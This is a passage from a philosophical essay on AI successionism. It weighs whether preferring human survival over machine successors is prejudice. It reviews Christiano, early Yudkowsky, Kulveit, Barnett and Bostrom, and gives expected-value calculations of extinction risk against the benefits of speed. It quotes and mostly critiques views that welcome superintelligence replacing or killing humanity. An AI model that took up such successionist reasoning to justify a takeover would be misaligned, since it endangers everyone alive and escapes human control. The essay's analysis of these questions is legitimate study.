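One commenter doubted that the octopus example helps. On an influential view, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and consciousness, joy and friendship are separate features that humans happen to have. Someone who holds this view can accept that consciousness evolved twice and still expect a highly capable machine not to be conscious.

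Other critics say that Barnett has shifted the burden of proof, since it is also a bold claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as ours. He answers that it could be either better or worse, and that without evidence we shouldn't assume it would be worse. But even if the uncertainty is perfectly balanced, option value can give an impartial utilitarian a reason to wait. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and a machine future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. Choosing now gives an expected value of 1 either way. If people first found out which kind of machines they were dealing with and then chose correctly, the expected value would be

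0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

This calculation includes no preference for humans. One commenter made essentially this reply, saying that if AIs turn out to deserve the universe, we can still let them have it later. Barnett objects that this privileges human values, because humans would make the later choice. The argument does depend on human judgement, since waiting would be worth only 1 if humans would keep the universe for themselves whatever they learned, but it doesn't require believing that humans matter more.

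Some of Barnett's critics say that they judge the future by human values, which AIs probably won't share. Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to show how arbitrary this sounds. Both sides fail to distinguish values that humans *hold* from values that are *about* humans. A North American, for example, may value everyone's happiness equally. If Ana judges machines by whether they are kind and happy, she is using values she holds as a human, but she isn't favouring humans.

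### Which machines would make good successors

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* recounts that the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI might be morally valuable. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, then for someone who goes by expected value, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI's.

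Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own aims would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to align them, though he said more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. He believed some unaligned AIs would be good successors, such as a simulated civilisation that evolves much as ours did and shows that it is willing to treat other civilisations well. He still preferred aligned AI because it leaves people time to reflect before they do anything irreversible.

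Christiano also distinguished whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it wants good things. A conscious machine, like a person, might deserve protection from pain and still be a terrible ruler. People who compare AIs to our children tend to miss this distinction. Christiano thought it equally reasonable to compare them to corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. He worried that companies would make AIs very good at seeming sympathetic, so that anyone who doubted their worth would look like a monster. He also recognised the opposite danger, that people would be cruel to machines that deserved sympathy.

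Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024) that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard both to avoid mistreating them and to keep them from threatening humanity. Anyone making the charge of speciesism could then point to real victims. Until such machines exist, people can avoid the conflict by not building them, which wrongs nobody by Ben's own principle.

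### What the word "prejudice" can settle

Ana and Ben may disagree about any of four questions, and an accusation of prejudice does different work in each.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Where prejudice could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Would the machines be conscious? | Evidence about minds | Demanding more evidence from a machine than from an alien, without a reason |
| Would they value anything good? | How people train them, and what counts as good | Assuming that unfamiliar aims are worthless |
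| May they, or their makers, kill the present generation? | The ethics of killing | Treating the victims' lives as less important because of their species |
| May kinship count? | Whether there are partial reasons, and how strong they are | Giving kinship more weight than it deserves |

Suppose a machine future would be worth three times a human one if the machines were conscious, and nothing if they weren't. An impartial utilitarian should prefer humans whenever the chance of consciousness is below one in three. If Ana puts it at 20%, she values the machine future at 0.6 times the human one, and can prefer the human one without favouring her own kind. But suppose she would put it at 60% for aliens who behaved exactly as the machines do. With that figure, the machine future would be worth 1.8 times the human one, and she should prefer it. If she can't explain the difference, then by the standard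 of accurate beliefs she is biased. She might explain it by pointing out that a machine trained on human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any, whereas aliens who had never met us couldn't have copied such talk.

The second question is similar, and Ben may be the prejudiced one if he assumes that any sufficiently intelligent machine will be good. Ana's answer to the third question doesn't have to depend on preferring humans. If it is wrong to kill people to replace them with happier people, it is also wrong to kill them to replace them with happier machines.

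This leaves kinship, which the charge of prejudice fits best. But the charge can't settle the question, because a prejudice is an unjustified preference, and Ana and Ben disagree about whether partiality to humans is justified. Suppose the machines that take over after the childless ending would be conscious, happy and good. If they supply all the welfare Ana wanted for later people, three of her four units remain. Two of these are for conserving something valuable that already exists, whether or not it is human, and only the last depends on her being human. With that last unit, she treats a 1% chance of this ending as equal to a 3% chance of the 99% disaster, and without it, to a 2% chance. So even if Ben persuades her that loyalty to her own species is a prejudice, she should still mind the replacement.

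People who welcome machine successors can test whether they also favor their own kind by imagining that equally happy and curious aliens would inherit the Earth instead. If they would regret this but welcome the machines because people built them, they too are giving weight to kinship.

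## Whether one can advocate the singularity and not mind catastrophe

Besides preferring machines, Ben advocates the singularity and says he wouldn't regret the end of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-documented person to have held similar views. He now argues that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but in his teens he wanted it built as fast as possible. He explained why on the mailing list of the extropians, who hoped technology would free people from ageing and other biological limits.

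### What Yudkowsky argued in the 1990s

In a reply about "Singularity-worship", Yudkowsky (1996) described how goals depend on other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to stop an itch, and dislikes the itch because evolution made it unpleasant. He thought most goals lead back like this to something that evolution or upbringing supplied without justification. He wanted a goal that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. Since he couldn't work out what it was, he adopted the "Interim Meaning" of finding the real one through the Singularity. He was sure that the resulting superintelligent minds, which he called Powers, would be ethical and wouldn't kill us. But he added that if human lives had no objective meaning, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms.

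By September 1998, Yudkowsky was less sure that we would survive. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalls that he had once expected to become a Power himself, but he now thought ethical Powers might take us apart for efficiency, even if we posed no threat. He gave several reasons for accepting this. Every earlier generation has died, and humanity will certainly be dead in a billion years. Dying while giving birth to something greater might give meaning to all our dead ancestors. Some generation will eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and he saw no reason to put it off. He added that "we might not die at all."

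These reasons don't support indifference. If creating something greater gives meaning to the dead, then dying out before creating it leaves something undone. That is a further-loss view, though the loss he would have regretted was that of the superintelligence. There is also an obvious reason to delay the choice, since people could live in the meantime and might choose better later.

He also wrote that his dedication hardly changed as the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%. About six billion people were alive then, so a 90% chance of killing everyone amounts to 5.4 billion expected deaths. If he thought humanity would otherwise survive, he was treating superintelligence as worth more than those lives. But if he thought humanity would otherwise destroy itself, a 90% risk was an improvement, and he could have accepted it for humanity's sake alone.

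He gave his clearest argument in December 1998, to a correspondent who said he would choose survival over logic. Yudkowsky (1998) replied roughly as follows:

1. Evolution gave people their basic goals, including survival, and those goals serve evolution's ends. Someone who puts survival first is only embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings".
2. There may be real answers about what to aim for, just as there are usually real objects behind what we see.
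3. If there are, we should want those answers, and the Singularity is the way to pursue them.
4. If there aren't, his goals are as good as anyone's.

The first step is a debunking argument, and it has the usual problem that evolution also gave him his curiosity. The fourth step is that nobody's goals are better than anyone else's, but then Ana's wish for humanity to survive is as good as his wish for superintelligence. She was mistaken only if some goals really are better than others and human survival isn't one of the better ones, and he gave no reason to believe the second part.

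In the same post he argued that a fast Singularity was also the best option for humanity. As technology improves, it takes fewer resources to create a superintelligence and fewer to destroy the world, until a single person with nanotechnology could do either. He thought delay would only increase the chance of destruction. So he did mind one catastrophe very much, the arrival of world-destroying weapons before superintelligence.

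Molloy (1999), another member of the list, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if things were "really that bad" he would side with the AIs. In the same message, Yudkowsky warned that an insane AI might be randomly destructive and would have nothing in common with us. Molloy went further and said he would rather have a demented machine destroy the biosphere than have humans do it. Whether machines or humans did it would make no difference to the victims. Molloy's preference expresses disgust at human violence, and someone can feel that disgust and still think a great deal would be lost.

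### How he changed his mind

Yudkowsky (2008) described his reversal in a series of essays, three of which appeared within a week. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs an argument he made in 1997, warning that his memory may be unreliable. It begins with the possibility that life has no meaning. If so, all outcomes are equally good and building a superintelligence makes no difference. Writing p for the probability that life has meaning,

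expected gain from building = p × (gain if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is always zero, so we can decide as if life has meaning. He then assumed that a superintelligence would discover that meaning and act on it. Anyone who said it would wipe out humanity was therefore saying either that doing so was right or that nothing was right.

Ignoring the second term is fine, because a case in which nothing matters can't favour either choice. The argument fails because it leaves out a third case, in which some things matter but no argument would make every possible mind care about them. Yudkowsky's own diagnosis is similar. He had assumed that "right" means whatever would compel any mind at all. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it (a gain of 10), a 30% chance that nothing matters (0), and a 40% chance that things matter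 and the superintelligence doesn't care (a loss of 10). The expected gain is

0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.

Without the third case it would have been +3.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky dates his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. Even if it isn't right to respect anyone's preferences in a meaningless world, those people would have a reason to oppose his project now and support a rival one, which would hinder his work even if life did have meaning. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his research institute and would probably prefer not to die. It seemed wrong to accept Atkins's help on a false understanding, so he began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality.

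The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which describes the design features that would make an AI benevolent. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he still considered this a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. He gave up his 1999 idea of a huge open-source project but still wanted to start programming as soon as there was enough money. He could admit a 10% chance of having been wrong, then 20%, but each time he adjusted his reasons and kept most of the strategy. Even in 2002 he thought his original plan might have worked.

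He recalls assuming that AI, unlike other technologies, couldn't be dangerous. That is hard to reconcile with his 1998 post, which accepts a painful death for the entire human race. Perhaps by "dangerous" he meant likely to do wrong, since on his old view, if the Powers killed everyone, they would be right to do so.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now call for a global ban on advanced AI but still appear to favour building a superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. So it is possible to want the singularity and also care a great deal about avoiding extinction.

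Ana shouldn't conclude too much from his change of mind, though. He gave up the belief that sufficient intelligence guarantees good aims, but someone who values intelligence whatever its aims never needed that belief. And the preference that first troubled him was people's wish not to be killed, which Ben already respects.

### Other advocates

Other well-known statements also tend not to express indifference to catastrophe. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose book gave Yudkowsky his purpose in life, wrote that history would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down" and the world would pass beyond our understanding. Someone who dreaded this outcome could make the same prediction.

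Jan Kulveit collects several more in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). "Successionism" is his word for ideologies that present AI replacing humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The roboticist Hans Moravec said he was less alarmed than many because he considered future machines our "mind children". Sutton said we guide our children without controlling them, until they grow into their own beings, and that AI will be no different. Both men compare AI to children, and parents don't normally expect their children to kill them. Sutton's calm reply about AIs wiping out humanity comes closer to Ben's view, but that reply was about DNA.

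Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, appeal to physics rather than kinship. One of their main writers, who calls himself Beff Jezos, claims that physics makes futures exponentially more likely if matter in them has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Effective accelerationists aim to help bring such futures about. But a likely future needn't be good, and his claim leaves open whether anyone in it is happy or even conscious. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. If they are right, opposing it may be futile, but we could still regret the outcome.

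A commenter on *Alignment and succession* defends a form of successionism that doesn't try to maximise any single quantity, such as entropy. The commenter would be delighted if an improved forest existed somewhere, but wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. Applied to minds, this reasoning supports adding superintelligence to the world while keeping humanity.

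Kulveit tries to explain why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad about becoming obsolete, frightened of catastrophe, and used to thinking of progress as good. An ideology that casts them as heroes on the right side of history, with a good future ahead, would ease all of these tensions. He therefore advises people to pause when an elegant solution flatters them.

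That is good advice for Ben, but it doesn't refute him, and Kulveit doesn't claim that it does. Opposing extinction can also make someone feel heroic. Kulveit's separate arguments are more useful. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then rely on the much stronger claim that whatever succession happens by default will be good. If humanity became much wiser and then chose to hand over control, that would be very different from losing it in a race between companies. Ben may well be right about the modest claim, but his wish for an early singularity depends on the stronger one.

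### Which catastrophes an advocate can accept

Whether someone can want the singularity and accept catastrophe depends on why he wants it. He might value intelligence itself, welfare wherever it occurs, the people alive now, or humanity. The table shows which endings each advocate can accept if he values only that one thing and expects the alternative to be good.

| What the advocate values | Everyone dies and there is no superintelligence | Superintelligence kills everyone and feels nothing | Superintelligence kills everyone and is happy | People peacefully have no children and superintelligence is happy |
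|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Welfare wherever it occurs | No | No | Yes, if there is more welfare overall | Yes, if there is more welfare overall |
| People alive now | No | No | No | Yes |
| Humanity | No | No | No | No |

None of them can accept the first ending, because an engineered plague or a nuclear war would kill the people who are supposed to build the superintelligence. An AI could also cause this ending if it was capable enough to kill everyone but not to survive without us.

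Someone who values intelligence should mind this ending more than Ana does. Suppose he thinks the loss of a superintelligent future would be as bad as 100 billion deaths. An extinction that prevented it would then be as bad as 108 billion deaths, compared with 39.6 billion for Ana. He should also fund pandemic defence instead of arms control, because the extra weight he gives extinction is above the roughly 71 billion at which pandemic defence becomes the better choice. If the survivors of a 99% disaster could rebuild and create a superintelligence later, he should agree with Parfit that the last 1% of deaths makes by far the greater difference.

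He also has little reason to hurry. If a superintelligent civilisation would last a million years, a year's delay loses about a millionth of its value. Waiting that year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by 0.0001 percentage points. So Yudkowsky's case for rushing in 1998 depended on his factual claim that delay made destruction more likely. Someone who rejects that claim and still wants to rush for the sake of intelligence must care much less about things the later they happen, which would be strange for someone who claims to take the long view.

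He can accept the second and third endings, but he doesn't need to want them. If a superintelligence could settle a million star systems, it would give up a millionth of its resources by leaving one to us. To want those endings, he would have to value that millionth more than eight billion lives, or think that coexistence is impossible. Yudkowsky wrote that efficiency might require our deaths, but he didn't say how much efficiency would be gained.

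An advocate who values welfare has to find out whether the machines would feel anything and whether they would be happy. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett compares replacement by AI to each human generation dying and the next taking over. He acknowledges that replacement would still be a disaster for the people who died. Older generations normally live out their lives first, so the comparison fits the fourth ending much better than the third.

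An advocate who cares about people alive now can accept the fourth ending because nobody dies early in it. He sees the singularity mainly as a way to cure diseases and stop ageing, so he minds any catastrophe that kills people, and he also has the strongest reason to hurry.

### How much risk a year is worth

Barnett argues that, from the standpoint of people alive now, accelerating AI is the better choice for anyone who puts the risk of extinction fairly low, such as below 15%. He reasons that advanced AI could cure ageing and other diseases, and that if it were delayed by years or decades, many people would die before those cures arrived. He accepts that delay would be rational if the risk were very high, such as above 50%.

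Bostrom gives the figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end nearly all of these deaths, and that bringing it forward by a year adds a probability x of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, someone who counts only present lives should accept the risk if

x × 8 billion < 62 million, so x < 0.78%.

Ana counts extinction as 39.6 billion deaths. For her,

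x × 39.6 billion < 62 million, so x < 0.16%.

She and Ben therefore disagree about risks between 0.16 and 0.78 percentage points per year gained. If she believed the superintelligence would be conscious, happy and good even after killing us, that would offset one of her four units of extra weight and raise her limit to about 0.2. On the total view, a failure that prevented 80 billion good lives and left nothing behind would lower the limit to 0.07, and one that prevented 100 trillion would lower it to 0.00006.

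Humanity could also go extinct from other causes while it waits. If superintelligence would remove a yearly extinction risk b, then bringing it forward by a year prevents that risk as well as the ordinary deaths. Writing D for those deaths and W for the badness of extinction measured in deaths, the limit becomes

x = D/W + b.

If b is 0.1 percentage points, Ben's limit rises to 0.88 and Ana's to 0.26. b counts in full however much weight someone gives extinction, because the same weight applies to the extinctions that superintelligence would prevent. Someone who believes, as Yudkowsky did in 1998, that other technologies are about to destroy the world could therefore hurry for Ana's reasons. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these two kinds of risk against each other. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for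 humanity, and he finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

These limits apply to the risk that hurrying *adds*. Barnett's 15% and 50% are total risks, so they aren't enough to decide whether to wait. Suppose we can launch a superintelligence now with a 15% risk of extinction, or in ten years with a lower risk. If we launch now, an average of 6.8 billion of the eight billion people alive survive. If we wait, about 620 million die first, leaving 7.38 billion. If the risk has fallen to 5% by then, an average of 7.01 billion survive, so even someone who counts only present lives should wait. If it has fallen only to 10%, an average of 6.64 billion survive, and that person should launch now. Ana should wait in both cases. Even in the 10% case, by her count, launching now leads to an average of 5.94 billion deaths (15% of 39.6 billion), and waiting leads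 to about 4.5 billion.

### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom works this problem out in much more detail. He thinks people are wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, and compares it instead to a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

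(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33%. The model also assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. If we apply the degree of caution he takes from health economics, the 97% limit falls to about 93%.

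The 97% is easy to misuse, because it compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom's later models allow people to wait while safety improves. They compare the yearly death rate before superintelligence (m₀, which he sets at 1/40) with the rate afterwards (m₁, or 1/1,400). If the risk at launch starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

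or immediately if this is negative. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, someone facing a 20% risk should wait about eight months, and someone facing a 50% risk about nine years. In both cases they launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

The result depends heavily on m₀. At a death rate of one in 40, 200 million of eight billion people would die in the first year, more than three times the number Bostrom gives. That rate produces the right average lifespan, but it puts too many deaths early on, because many people alive now are young. With the actual rate of about 0.78%, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the risk is about 6%, and someone facing a 20% risk should wait about 11 years, not eight months. The right wait is somewhat shorter, because people's death rates will rise as they age. Even so, counting only the people alive now gives much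 less support for hurrying than the simple model suggests.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety work would go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly. He therefore suggests reaching that point quickly, then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. If effective treatments for ageing came from elsewhere, far fewer people would die during the wait, and a much longer delay could be best. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent.

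Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls arguing for faster AI in the present circumstances "abhorrent". He is 58 and thinks an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65, so he isn't objecting only on behalf of distant generations. Bostrom recognises that an 80-year-old may have nothing to lose by an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. To choose a date for everyone, we would need to decide how to weigh the old against the young, and whether anyone may gamble with other people's lives this way.

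A more important objection for Ana is that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but some people alive now also want humanity to continue after them. If we count what present people want, as we did with Turner's wish for his pictures, some of Ana's extra weight belongs in the calculation even though future people are excluded from it. Bostrom acknowledges that people may have preferences about future generations, but his models leave those preferences out. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the paper omits other important factors and that he may never write the planned analysis from an impersonal perspective. Such an analysis might well favour longer delays, since he argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be best if it lowers existential risk.

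### What Ben can consistently hold

We can find out what Ben values by offering him a choice between a superintelligence now, with a 15% chance of failure, and one in ten years, with a 10% chance of failure. Suppose first that failure kills everyone and leaves no superintelligence.

If he wants the singularity for the sake of people alive now, the figures above show that he should choose to have it now. His position is consistent. He minds the deaths but sees no further loss in the empty world, and he hurries because people are already dying. It is misleading to say that he doesn't mind catastrophe, since he minds it as much as the deaths and suffering warrant. If waiting would lower the risk to 5%, he should wait.

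An advocate who wants the singularity because he values intelligence or welfare in general should accept a ten-year delay even if it only raises the chance of a vast future from 85% to 90%, since ten years hardly matter by comparison. He also has to give up the claim that an empty world is nothing to regret.

Now suppose that a failure means the superintelligence kills everyone and carries on without us. The Ben who values intelligence should launch now, because he gets what he wants either way, and his position is consistent too. Launching now even means fewer deaths overall, since about 620 million people would die during the wait. But on average the superintelligence would kill about 1.2 billion of the people alive now if he launches now, and 740 million if he waits. Since he grants that the killing would be terrible, he would have to argue that saving a larger number from ageing and disease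 justifies the roughly 460 million additional killings, and that he may impose the risk on people who haven't agreed to it. If he values welfare instead, he also needs evidence that the superintelligence would be happy enough to make up for the loss of human lives.

If Ben wants the singularity for humanity's sake, he should wait in both versions, and he and Ana are on the same side. If he wants humans gone even when both species could flourish together, he is a pro-extinctionist about *Homo sapiens*, and calling Ana biased doesn't support that view.

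Ben could say that he wants none of these things and just wants to see a superintelligence built, as a climber wants to reach a summit. He could then consistently be calm about a catastrophe that prevented this, if he can accept not achieving his ambition. But his ambition doesn't entitle him to risk the lives of people who never agreed to it.

Ben can advocate the singularity without minding the empty world if he wants it for people alive now or as a personal ambition, but not if he thinks the world would be missing something without a superintelligence. Then he too regrets the loss of a future that nobody would be there to miss, and he can't call Ana biased for doing the same.
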